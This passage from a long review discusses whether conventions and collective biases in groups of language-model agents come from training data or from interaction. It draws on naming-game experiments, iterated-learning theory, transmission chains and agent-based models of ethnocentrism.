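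The models couldn't have learned about M from the study itself, which first appeared in October 2024, after Meta had released Llama 3.1. The training data of later models may well include it, so anyone who repeats the Q and M game on a model from 2026 should use different letters.

In the version of their paper that *PNAS* published in August 2026, Flint and colleagues add that the standard naming game can only amplify a preference that agents already have. To their knowledge, no naming game model creates a collective bias among neutral agents or overturns an initial preference, so language models had no published example of either effect to imitate. They also tried a version in which agents exchange brief written reasons for their choices. Neutral agents again developed a collective bias, which grew with the size of the group, but the researchers have not yet tested whether these groups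 overturn an initial preference.

The Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned an agreement on Q are more direct evidence, because according to theory, common sense and the models' own advice, they should have stayed with it. Models that were recalling coordination games from their training data would be expected to stay. Flint Ashery and colleagues rightly treat the groups' behavior as a challenge to the leakage argument, but a preference for M that Llama acquired in training for an unrelated reason would explain it just as well.

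Their other arguments are less convincing. They say that an agent following a script would ignore a committed minority, so the minority's success shows that agents respond to what happens in the game. Barrie and Törnberg never denied this, and an agent that copies its partner after a miss would give way to a committed minority whether or not it had learned to do so from a book. But recall can't explain why M was harder to overturn than Q in the Llama groups.

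Flint Ashery and colleagues also call collective bias non-deterministic, meaning that different groups can settle on different words, and offer this as a reason to doubt that it comes from training. The Claude groups did vary in this way, but the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 groups chose M every time. Such variation is no evidence against training anyway, because agents with a slight learned preference would also produce mixed results.

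They add that in any experiment of this kind, a model may recognise a game without its prior knowledge affecting how it plays, since the prompt could override that knowledge. They cite experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Language models in these experiments behaved neither like typical people nor like players who knew the theory. They admit that it is difficult to test conclusively whether the prompt has this effect.

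### The charge that the code forces agreement

Barrie and Törnberg separately criticize the simulation program. They say that after two agents match, the code cuts each agent's list of words down to the matching one, which makes later matches on that word more likely. If so, it is trivial that the model picks the word again.

In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues don't deny that agents retain the matched word. They call the rule an integral part of the naming game and say the interesting question is how pairs that have agreed on different words all come to use the same one. They add that pruning can't explain a collective bias because it treats every word alike. This is correct, by the symmetry argument given earlier.

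The follow-up experiments show that neither convergence nor collective bias requires pruning. In the version that Flint and colleagues used, the program drops old rounds from an agent's memory but never deletes a word from the options, so the agent can choose either word whatever it remembers. Groups still converged for nearly every model and pair of words, and they still had collective biases.

The original measurements support the same conclusion. Llama 3.1 occasionally chose another letter even after two matches in a row on Q, so Q was not its only remaining option. The agent kept its letter almost every time because the model gave that letter a high probability.

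### Simulations that stand in for people

Recall is a more serious problem for studies that use language models as substitutes for human subjects. The September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports an audit of 576 such simulations from 350 papers. The name stands for six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another and carry memories between rounds. Their prompts should exert minimal control over the outcome, and the agents should be unaware of the experiment's purpose. Researchers should test for realism by comparing the results with human data.

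The researchers searched four databases and used three language models to screen the papers by majority vote, with two people checking a sample of 100. They applied written rules to decide whether each simulation met six requirements. They found that 91.1% of the simulations failed at least one requirement and only 14 met all six. These failures vary greatly in importance, though. A simulation fails if its agents all have the same profile, or if its researchers compared it with a mathematical model instead of human data, even when nothing in the prompt influenced the result.

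To test for awareness, the researchers gave the instructions from each simulation to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the experiment was about. The models identified the phenomenon and its mechanism in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in an earlier pilot with models such as GPT-4o. The researchers take this increase as a sign that the problem grows as models improve, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so part of the difference may come from the choice of papers. The six models are also newer than most of those used in the simulations, and their training data may include the papers they were asked to identify.

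On average, the same six models classified 50.6% of the prompts as steering agents towards the expected result. Their classifications differed widely on which prompts did so, with GPT-5.6 Terra flagging 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27%, so the average is a rough guide at best.

The researchers then repeated five published experiments with better controls, and four of the results shrank or changed.

| Experiment | Change to the design | Original result | Result after the change |
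|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% of agents believed it | 33% believed it |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents inferred relationships from conversation, with no labels | 61% of groups fitted the theory | 34% fitted it |
| Message passed along a chain | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | Meaning drifted slowly | Meaning drifted faster |
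| Following the majority | Agents held a discussion and saw no count of others' answers | Odds of switching about 1.5 times as high | Less switching |
| Growth of a friendship network | Agents talked to each other and saw no counts of friends | A few agents had very many friends | Much the same pattern |

The fake-news and message-chain results don't show that training data explain group behaviour, because the researchers had asked in their prompts for the behaviour they later reported. The behaviour therefore came from the prompts, not from training or interaction.

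The experiment on friends and enemies provides better evidence of leakage than Barrie and Törnberg's questions do, because the agents used a published theory while playing. Balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider published in 1946, holds that two friends should share their friends and their enemies. When the prompt labelled every relationship, agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning and chose accordingly. However, the new design also withheld information that an agent would need to follow the theory, and giving the agents varied profiles had already lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 of the total 26 percentage points. Recognition of the theory therefore probably accounts for only part of the fall.

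Showing agents in the friendship network how many friends everyone had could have reminded them of a well-known theory in which popular people attract more friends. The pattern remained when the agents weren't shown those numbers, so the result of a recognisable experiment doesn't necessarily depend on agents recognising it.

The audit's requirements apply to claims about human society, and the researchers explicitly exclude studies that test only whether a group of machines behaves in a certain way. Their criticism therefore applies to the comparison between the letter game and human conventions, but not to findings of collective bias in AI systems that a company plans to deploy, even if those findings show nothing about people.

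### Separating the causes of agreement

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) object to treating agreement as proof of a social norm. Members of a group may all contribute to a common fund because they expect it of one another, because contributing pays, or because they copy what they see. Their paper, *Behavior is Not Enough*, lists the letter game among the studies that infer norms or group agreement from behaviour alone. They propose asking agents what they expect and running the system with one part removed at a time (ablation).

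They applied this to groups of four agents playing a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, each agent had ten points and chose how many to give to the group. The program multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each point given returned only 0.4 points to the contributor but 1.6 to the group as a whole. Depending on the condition, agents could discuss their contributions first, give each other ratings that decided who they would play with later, or privately report what others typically gave and what people ought to give.

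Asking for these reports raised contributions in all four models tested, by between 0.58 and 1.39 points. Discussion did not raise contributions and sometimes lowered them, but it made agents' estimates of the typical contribution much more alike. By the last rounds, these estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10 points with discussion and 0.32 without it. The ratings identified agents who gave little but hardly changed what they gave. Similar levels of cooperation therefore had different causes, which final contributions alone would not have shown.

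The only change that reliably raised contributions was asking the agents to report their expectations, a measurement that affected play because the program put the reports back into their prompts. A model that has just described its expectations plays differently from one that hasn't. This is another reason not to assume that answers to Barrie and Törnberg's questions describe an agent in the middle of a game.

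The objection applies to the letter game in one respect. Flint Ashery and colleagues define a convention as an outcome that everyone expects, but their experiments recorded the models' choices, not their expectations. The models were also told that there was only one other player, so a model may have expected "Player 2" to choose M without expecting anything of a group. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of a shared choice than of a shared expectation, but the finding of collective bias depends only on the shared choice.

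*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) similarly argues that researchers can't identify the rule behind a collective pattern from the pattern alone, and that they should measure what happens when they intervene. Passaro and colleagues' network experiments satisfy this standard because they changed only which agents could meet. But this kind of intervention doesn't change the model's training, so it can't show how much of the result depends on that training.

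### Narrow leakage and the broader claim

Data leakage in the narrow sense means that a model recalls a particular experiment or the theory behind it. If this explained the results, a model should behave differently when it can't recognise the game and have no consistent preference where the literature has none. The consistent choice of M contradicts the second prediction, so narrow leakage may help to explain why agents agree, but it can't by itself explain why they agree on M.

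A broader claim is that every tendency of a trained model comes from its data, whether or not the data mention the experiment. Llama might prefer M after two misses, for example, because of how the letters appear in computer code, initials or exam questions. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) is more moderate. It stresses that language-model agents start with extensive knowledge of social behaviour, unlike agents that learn everything by playing, and calls for research on how this knowledge and interaction together produce group behaviour.

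There is a good argument that the broad claim is nearly right about individual agents in the letter game. Training software represents Q and M as code numbers, gives both random starting values and adjusts those values by the same procedure. If someone swapped the two letters throughout the training data and retrained the model, each letter would be treated as the other had been, and any preference that came from the data would swap too. A preference for M must therefore come from the data, including the fine-tuning data, or from the random starting values.

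Even so, the broad claim doesn't fully explain what a group does. Passaro and colleagues' GPT-4o agents had the same training whether their groups settled on "she" or "he", so their training data can't account for the difference. The claim is also hard to refute, because someone could attribute any result to the data afterwards. To test it, someone would have to identify a feature of the data and predict how the group would behave if that feature changed.

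### Tests that could settle more of the question

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model could have seen, but point out that this is difficult because the game would also have to capture some human behaviour that researchers care about. *NormGym* (2026) partly follows this suggestion by placing language-model agents in communities with unfamiliar norms. The agents learned only from their own violations, not from seeing other agents break or follow the norms. This would be expected if models depend on familiar situations, but it doesn't conflict with the letter game's results, because agents in that game see only the rounds they played themselves.

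A simpler test would keep the familiar wording but change the payoffs so that the textbook move loses. For example, the program could deduct points when an agent repeats a letter that has just won. An agent that adapts at once is responding to the payoffs, while one that keeps repeating the letter even after several losses is probably relying on what it learned about the usual game.

The audit proposes a more direct test using models trained only on historical documents, such as Talkie-13B and Ranke-4B, which shouldn't know about experiments devised after about 1950, including the naming game. If groups of these models still converged and favoured one word, recall of the naming game couldn't be the reason. A failure to converge would be harder to interpret, because a small model trained on old text may not understand the instructions.

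Historical models can't test the broad claim, since they too learned from human writing. To test it, researchers could train several small models on the same text from different random starting values, then train another set with Q and M swapped throughout the text. If the data explain the preference, groups from the first set should all favour one letter and groups from the second set the other. If the winner varies among models trained on identical text, chance during training matters as well. This would be very expensive with a model the size of Llama 3.1. Researchers could start more cheaply with Olmo-3, whose training data and intermediate versions are public, by searching its data for descriptions of the game and having versions from each stage of training play it.

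Other tests look for signs of recall in the model itself. Barrie and Törnberg mention perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the *n* words or word-pieces of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each based on the text before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain at each step as a choice among ten equally likely continuations. An unusually low perplexity for the wording of an experiment suggests that the wording was in the training data. But simple, conventional prose also has low perplexity, so the prompt's score would need to be compared with that of new text of similar difficulty. The test would also fail to detect that a model had learned the theory from text with different wording.

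They also suggest using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. Researchers could look for a feature that is active when the model reads about coordination games and check whether it is also active during play. Finding it active would only show again that the model recognises the game. To test whether the model relies on that recognition, researchers could suppress the feature and measure the agent's choice probabilities again for every possible memory. If the probabilities hardly changed, the model could recognise the game without relying on that recognition to play it.

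## The view that interaction selects and magnifies what training put there

A third view comes from research on cultural evolution, which studies how stories, habits and languages change as people copy them from one another. It holds that training gives each agent a set of tendencies, and that repeated copying determines which of them a group ends up with. It agrees with the training view that the tendencies exist before agents interact, but holds that people could not predict which will dominate from a complete list of them.

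Psychologists and linguists worked out much of the theory about twenty years ago, to explain why human languages have so much in common.

### Chains of learners

In iterated learning, each learner learns from what the previous learner produced. The first hears some sentences, guesses which language they came from and speaks that language to the second, who does the same for the third. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if every learner follows Bayes' rule:

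*P*(*h* | *d*) = *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*)

Here *h* is a hypothesis about which language the speaker uses and *d* is what the learner has heard. *P*(*h*) is the prior, the probability the learner gives the hypothesis before hearing anything, and *P*(*h* | *d*) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The prior stands for everything that makes one language easier to adopt than another, including knowledge from other areas and limits on memory. In a language model, it would cover the effects of the training data and the training procedure.

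Suppose each learner samples, meaning it picks a language at random according to the posterior probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, over successive learners, the chance that a learner speaks a given language then converges to that language's prior probability. This limit doesn't depend on what the first learner heard or how much each learner hears, as long as any language can eventually give way to any other.

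The core of the proof is short. If speakers already use each language as often as the prior predicts, learners will hear each possible *d* with probability *P*(*d*). The chance that the next learner picks *h* is then

Σ_*d* *P*(*h* | *d*) *P*(*d*) = *P*(*h*) Σ_*d* *P*(*d* | *h*) = *P*(*h*)

because the probabilities of everything a speaker of *h* might say add up to 1. So once a chain has reached the prior, it stays there. It gets there because the first learner's evidence enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner.

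As an example, take two languages, A and B. Each learner hears one signal, which matches the speaker's language 80% of the time, and each has a prior of 0.6 for A. After an A signal, the probability of A is 0.48/0.56, or 0.857. After a B signal, it is 0.12/0.44, or 0.273. A learner taught by a speaker of A therefore picks A with probability 0.8 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.273 = 0.740, and one taught by a speaker of B picks A with probability 0.2 × 0.857 + 0.8 × 0.273 = 0.390. If *θ* is the long-run share of learners who speak A, then

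*θ* = 0.740*θ* + 0.390(1 − *θ*)

and *θ* is 0.6, the same as the prior. Each learner shrinks the remaining distance from 0.6 to about 35% of what it was, so after five learners almost nothing is left of the starting point.

In an experiment Kalish (2007) reports in *Iterated Learning*, people learned a function from the previous participant's answers, and over successive participants the answers converged on the participants' own biases.

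### How the choice of language changes the result

The result depends on learners sampling a language from the posterior. A learner could instead always pick the language with the higher posterior probability, which gives it the best chance of matching its teacher. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, showed that when learners do this, the prior no longer predicts the outcome.

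In the example with a prior of 0.6, a single signal outweighs the prior, so this kind of learner adopts whichever language it hears. Each language has a 20% chance of being lost at each step, and the chain spends half its time on each. With a prior of 0.9, A still has a probability of 0.18/0.26, or 0.69, after a B signal, so the learner picks A whatever it hears, and B disappears. The learner's behavior changes where the prior equals the reliability of the signal, at 0.8.

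| Prior for A | Long-run share of A, samplers | Long-run share of A, learners who pick the likelier language |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The same individual bias can survive unchanged, vanish or take over completely, depending on how the agents choose. An observer could not infer the bias from the chain's output alone, since a long-run share of one half, for example, is compatible with any prior from 0.2 to 0.8.

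Weak biases can also grow without taking over. Griffiths and Kalish's own version of the example includes some signals that fit both languages equally well. Suppose half of all signals are like this. A learner who hears one has only the prior to go on and picks A. With a prior of 0.6, speakers of B are now followed by speakers of A 60% of the time, while speakers of A are followed by speakers of B only 10% of the time. This gives A a long-run share of 0.6/0.7, or 86%. A prior of 0.51 would give the same figure. If the learners were samplers, A's long-run share would equal its prior.

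Dowman and colleagues found much greater magnification in a larger model. Each language in their model assigns four meanings to any of four classes, roughly as a grammar sorts verbs into conjugations, which gives 256 possible languages. The prior slightly favours regularity. A language that puts all four meanings in one class is about 1.7 times as probable as one that puts each in a different class. Four of the 256 languages are completely regular, and together they have a prior probability of 2.3%. When learners picked the most likely language after hearing ten examples, the regular languages' share rose to 58%. It was 70% with six examples and 84% with three, because the prior determines the learner's choice more often when there is less evidence. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) later published a paper with the same title on the magnification of weak biases.

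Language models can resemble either kind of learner, depending on the temperature their operator sets. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from its own probabilities, and near 0 it picks the most likely answer. If those probabilities behaved like a Bayesian posterior, the setting of 0.5 that Flint and colleagues used would leave a prior of 0.6 almost unchanged but raise a prior of 0.9 to 0.96. This is a big assumption, because nobody has shown that language models update on evidence in this way.

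The result for samplers also does not carry over from chains to groups. If samplers with a prior of 0.6 each hear three signals from three different members of a large population but treat them as coming from one speaker, the share speaking A settles at about 0.66. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reviews simulations in which the same learners behave differently in chains and in more complex populations. It also cites work by Navarro and colleagues on chains that mix learners with different biases, in which the stronger biases dominate. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) compares a Bayesian model with an experiment on adults learning an artificial language, and also concludes that the relationship between learners' biases and the resulting language is not straightforward.

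### Telephone games

In a transmission chain, each person retells a story to the next, as in the children's game of telephone. Psychologists have used these chains since the 1930s to see which parts of a story survive retelling. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) ran one with a language model. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) report in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* that the model's retellings showed biases like those in people's retellings, including biases towards gender stereotypes and negative information. The most likely source of these biases is human writing, which models learn from.

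Perez and colleagues ran much longer chains with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. Each chain started with one of 20 texts written by people. Depending on the task, the model rephrased the text without changing its meaning, took inspiration from it, or continued it, then passed the result to a fresh copy of itself, for 50 steps. The main experiment ran five chains for each combination of model, task and starting text, for a total of 1,800. Software scored every text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

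The researchers wanted to know whether texts that start far apart end up alike, which would suggest an attractor, a kind of text towards which the chain drifts from many starting points. For each model, task and property, they fitted a straight line to the scores:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

A text that starts with a score of *I*/(1 − *s*) ends with the same score, so the attractor is at that score. The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*, the share of a text's distance from the attractor that disappears over the chain. For example, if *I* were 0.6 and *s* were 0.25, the attractor would be at 0.8 with a strength of 0.75, so a text that started at 0 would end at 0.6.

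Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and texts quickly moved to a level near zero. Attraction was also stronger in freer tasks. It was strongest for "continue", weaker for "take inspiration" and weakest for "rephrase". This fits the message-chain result in the PIMMUR audit, where meaning drifted faster when the prompt no longer included an instruction to be accurate. The direction of change sometimes differed between models. Texts got shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama, and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mistral's Mixtral.

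The result of one rewriting often failed to predict the results of later ones. For most combinations, the scores kept moving away from those after the first step. When the task was to take inspiration, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model produced less toxic text than the smaller Llama at first, but by the ninth step the Llama texts were much less toxic. A developer who chose the less toxic model based on a single answer would have picked the more toxic one for a long chain.

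Perez and colleagues found a theoretical attractor in all 72 combinations of model, task and property, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Any fitted line with a slope between −1 and 1 implies an attractor, and errors in scoring the starting texts would flatten the slope even if the texts were not moving toward any particular value. A straight line can also have only one attractor, yet the positivity scores of both Llama models gathered around two separate values. The better evidence is that attractors estimated from the first ten steps roughly matched the texts' scores after fifty.

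Fine-tuning moved the attractors in two models that the researchers tested before and after it. The fine-tuned versions drifted towards shorter and more difficult texts and were more strongly attracted to low toxicity. Training therefore helps determine where a chain ends up, and repetition takes it there. This is the third view in its simplest form, though the chains are hardly social, because no agent answers another and one model rewriting its own output fifty times in separate conversations would produce the same texts.

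Perez and colleagues avoid the Bayesian approach because they doubt that language models have priors in the way people do. Ren and colleagues (2024) used it with models that learned from examples in their prompts. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) summarises the finding as a gradual amplification of subtle biases, and argues that repeated transmission slowly fits text to models' preferences rather than people's. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) extends the analogy to models fine-tuned on earlier models' output, where giving each generation a large set of 50,000 passages slowed amplification but did not stop it.

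Amplification also occurs without language models. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes simulations by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which small neural networks learned words like "all" and "most" from one another. The languages started out random and became orderly over 300 generations of ten networks each, because the networks learned some kinds of meaning slightly more easily than others. This tendency came from how the networks learn, so "what training put there" has to include the learning procedure as well as the data.

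### Cooperation across generations

Copying can also be selective, with some agents leaving more descendants than others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, built this into a game about generosity. Twelve agents running the same model each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents were paired at random, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, who received double that amount. No pair met twice, so donors couldn't expect direct repayment. But they saw what the recipient had last given to someone else, and could follow that chain back up to three rounds.

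After the last round, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies and joined the next game. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Cooperation grew across generations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell slightly in every run of GPT-4o, and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the best run of each model, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to open with a donation of 40%, and one in the tenth planned 62%. GPT-4o agents in the same two generations planned 20% and 6%.

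The models also differed when donors could give up some of their own resources to take resources away from a recipient. Gemini agents did so in 14.29% of encounters and became much poorer as a group, while Claude agents did so in only 0.06% and became richer.

The rules were the same for every model, so they alone can't explain these differences. The choice of model doesn't fully explain the results either, because two of the five Claude runs failed to develop cooperation. In those two, first-generation agents gave away 44% and 47% of their resources on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs some minimum level of generosity at the start. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin, since the two least generous starts would match the two failures by chance one time in ten.

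The cause of the growth is also unclear. Generous agents may have survived more often because others rewarded them, or Claude may write a more generous strategy whenever it revises an old one, in which case cooperation would grow even if survival were random. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they would need another experiment to separate the two explanations. They also note that this kind of game may be more common in one model's training data than in another's, so the recall explanation remains possible.

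### Selection without strategy

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison. Its 20 agents all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before its task. Each agent solved one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, the model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents "with variation".

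One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. A neutral condition used no money, and the program replaced two agents at random each round. The agents had no memory and did not know the rules, so they could not plan around them. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
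|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The same model produced one population that was nearly always right and another that was nearly always wrong. The second market charged for words but did not penalise correct answers. Claude gets more sums right when it writes out its working, so the charge favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", and accuracy fell as answers got shorter. The link between working and accuracy came from the model and appeared in all three conditions, but the market determined whether the population moved towards longer, more accurate answers or shorter, less accurate ones.

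When agents were replaced at random, so that prompts were copied without selection, accuracy rose by 29 points, about half the rise in the market that fined errors. This was apparently because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. The rise wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It may also overstate how much copying alone contributed to the market result, since random replacement changed nearly three times as many agents per round. Still, Pilgrim and colleagues couldn't attribute the longer answers in that market to selection, and Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out the same bias in rewriting.

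These agents never communicated, and affected each other only through which of them went bankrupt and whose prompt the program copied. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection can bring out one of a model's tendencies, but it didn't test the effects of conversation among agents.

### Drift between separated groups

Copying also changes groups when no option has an advantage. In Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition, an average of 6.7 of the 20 original prompts still had descendants after 25 rounds. The others died out because the program happened not to copy them. This is called cultural drift, a change in what a group says or does that comes from chance in who copies whom.

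Two groups that don't copy from each other will drift separately. Take the earlier example in which people adopt one another's words at random, and let *p* be the share of each group that starts with the first word. A group ends on that word with probability *p*, so two separate groups end on different words with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 50% if the words start out equally common and 48% if they start at six to four. Larger groups take longer to agree. From an even start, the members of a group of ten copy about six times each before they all agree, while the members of a group of 10,000 copy about 7,000 times each.

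If this view is right, copies of one model used by two organisations that never exchange messages can acquire different habits. One company's agents might favour a certain supplier, for example, while another's do not. Training data can explain how likely each habit was to develop, but not why the two companies' agents differ, because the data were the same. Human languages seem to diverge in a similar way. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* argues from simulations of colour naming that each language's history, as well as the biology all speakers share, constrains its later development.

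The existing experiments show differences of this kind, though nobody designed them to test for drift. The Claude groups in the letter game split 26 to 14, so two groups chosen at random would disagree 47% of the time. Vallinder and Hughes's five Claude societies used the same model and prompts, but only three became cooperative.

Large groups should differ from each other much less than small ones, at least when the agents' choices lean one way, because luck averages out. Based on the results Flint and colleagues report for GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African", two separate groups would disagree 47% of the time at the smallest of four group sizes, 40% at the second, 4% at the third and never at the largest. Drift is therefore a good explanation for differences between small teams of agents, but not for a bias that keeps recurring.

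### Reversal and other difficult cases

The third view combines the main points of its two rivals, that tests of lone agents can miss what a group will do (Ashery and colleagues) and that a group's behaviour draws on what its members learned in training (Barrie and Törnberg). It conflicts with Ashery and colleagues if they mean that a bias can appear among identical agents with no lopsided tendency anywhere, and with Barrie and Törnberg if they mean that the training data are enough to predict the outcome.

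Reversal is the hardest case for this view because magnification alone can't produce it. In the example with equally reliable signals, A always has at least half of the chain when the prior favours A.

Unequal copying can produce a reversal, however. Suppose that speakers of B send the right signal 95% of the time and speakers of A only 70%. Learners still have a prior of 0.6 for A and pick the likelier language. They adopt whatever they hear, so A gives way to B 30% of the time and B gives way to A only 5% of the time. In the long run A's share is 0.05/0.35, or 14%, even though every learner would choose A if it had heard nothing. (Samplers would stay at 0.6, because their result holds for signals of any reliability.)

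Something similar probably explains the reversals in the naming game, where agents may initially favour one word but hold on to the other more firmly once they have used it. If so, the group selects a tendency that came from training, but a test of agents' first choices doesn't measure that tendency. The reversals therefore fit the claim that interaction selects tendencies from training better than the claim that it magnifies them.

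This view risks explaining any result, because a model has so many tendencies that someone could always find one that fits afterward and say that interaction selected it. The claim is informative only if researchers measure the tendencies first and then predict which one interaction will select. Flint and colleagues come close to this, since their stored tables and equation predict which agreements will last. Perez and colleagues' forecast of step 50 from the first ten steps is a weaker test, because it starts from chains that are already running.

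Even a measured tendency may not be enough to predict what a group will do. The theory of chains does not predict the switch from "she" to "he" in Passaro and colleagues' GPT-4o groups, because a chain has only one possible arrangement. To explain the switch, an account of selection would need to include who meets whom, and much of the explanation would then lie in the interaction.

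## Whether group bias can arise in agents with no human training data

Experiments on language models can't show that interaction alone produces group bias, because every language model has learned from text in which people discriminate against each other. Social scientists avoid this problem by using agent-based models, which simulate many agents that follow a few simple rules and aren't trained on human data. If such agents come to favour one group over another, group bias doesn't require human training data, although the data might still be its main cause in language models.

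### Cultures that stay apart

Axelrod (1997), in *The Dissemination of Culture*, asked why cultural differences survive if people become more alike whenever they interact. His agents occupy fixed places on a square grid. Each agent's culture is a list of features, such as language or religion, and each feature has one of several values, called traits. The program repeatedly picks an agent and one of its neighbours at random. The chance that they interact equals the share of features on which they match. If they interact, the agent copies one of the neighbour's traits that it doesn't have.

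In Axelrod's model, every interaction makes two agents more alike, yet a run can end with several distinct cultures. Agents with nothing in common never interact, so copying stops once every pair of neighbours is either identical or different in every feature. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* shows that every run eventually reaches such a state.

The number of possible traits matters a great deal. If there are *f* features with *q* traits each, two neighbours with random cultures have nothing in common with probability

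(1 − 1/*q*)^*f*

With five features, the share of neighbouring pairs that start out unable to influence each other is 3% when each feature has two possible traits and 59% when it has ten. Lanchier (2012), in *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited*, proved that a population arranged in a line moves towards a single culture when there are two features and two traits, but stops changing while still split into many cultural groups when the traits sufficiently outnumber the features.

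This outcome depends on the assumption that complete strangers never influence each other. *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (Flache and Macy, 2011) reports that later studies found the diversity collapses if traits occasionally change at random. One chance match between two opposed neighbours is enough for them to start copying each other. Axelrod's agents never help or harm anyone, so his model explains how separate groups could form and last, but not why one group would treat another badly.

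### Helping one's own colour

In Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's model in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), each agent has one of four colours and two inherited rules, one for whether it helps neighbours of its own colour and one for whether it helps neighbours of other colours. The colours have no other effect. An agent starts each round with a 12% chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three. Offspring inherit their parent's colour and rules, apart from rare mutations, and settle in an empty place next to the parent. Agents die at random, and newcomers with random colours and rules keep arriving.

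By the end of the runs, 76% of agents were ethnocentric, meaning they helped only agents of their own colour. The share would have been about 25% if none of the four possible combinations of rules had an advantage.

Ethnocentric agents do well because they reproduce more than generous agents at the border between two colours. Suppose agents on one side help only their own colour, agents on the other side help everyone, and each border agent has two neighbours of each colour. An ethnocentric border agent receives help from across the border without giving any, so its chance of reproducing is 12 + 2 × (3 − 1) + 2 × 3 = 22%. The generous agent facing it has a chance of 12 + 2 × (3 − 1) − 2 × 1 = 14%. The ethnocentric side therefore tends to fill empty places along the border.

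Group bias arises here mainly because offspring settle beside their parents. A neighbour of the same colour is therefore probably a relative with the same rules, and is likely to return help. If offspring settled at random, colour would not predict how a neighbour behaves, and agents would lose by helping and gain nothing in return.

Hammond and Axelrod argued that favouritism allows groups to sustain cooperation that would otherwise fail. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, found that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups, which undermines the idea that cooperation requires favouritism. Bausch also found that the original findings are sensitive to the model's assumptions about geography. Favouritism can still spread among agents that see colours, but that result holds for a particular layout.

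### Prejudice through reputation and copying

*Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) replaces family ties with reputation. Its 100 agents take turns deciding whether to donate, and a donor gives up 0.7 units for every unit the recipient gains. Donating raises an agent's reputation, and refusing lowers it unless the recipient's reputation is worse than the agent's own. The strategy that usually wins is to donate to agents whose reputation is at least as good as one's own.

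Each agent also has a level of prejudice, *α*, which can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. It multiplies an outsider's reputation by 1 − *α* before making the comparison. For example, a donor with a reputation of 3 would normally help a recipient with a reputation of 4. If the donor's prejudice is 0.5 and the recipient is an outsider, the 4 counts as 2 and the donor refuses. The donor's own group regards this refusal as justified, so the donor keeps its money and its standing within the group. (Taken literally, the same multiplication would make an outsider's bad reputation look better, since half of −4 is −2.)

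After 5,000 donation games, some agents copy another agent's strategy. Successful agents are the most likely to be copied, and strategies occasionally mutate. Populations that started with no prejudice became prejudiced when agents dealt mainly with their own group. All three settings in the table produced cooperation in about 70% of cases.

| Donation games within the group | Copying within the group | Average prejudice |
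|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 50% | 0–0.1 |
| 20–70% | 30% | 0.3–0.4 |
| 80–90% | 90% | 0.6–0.7 |

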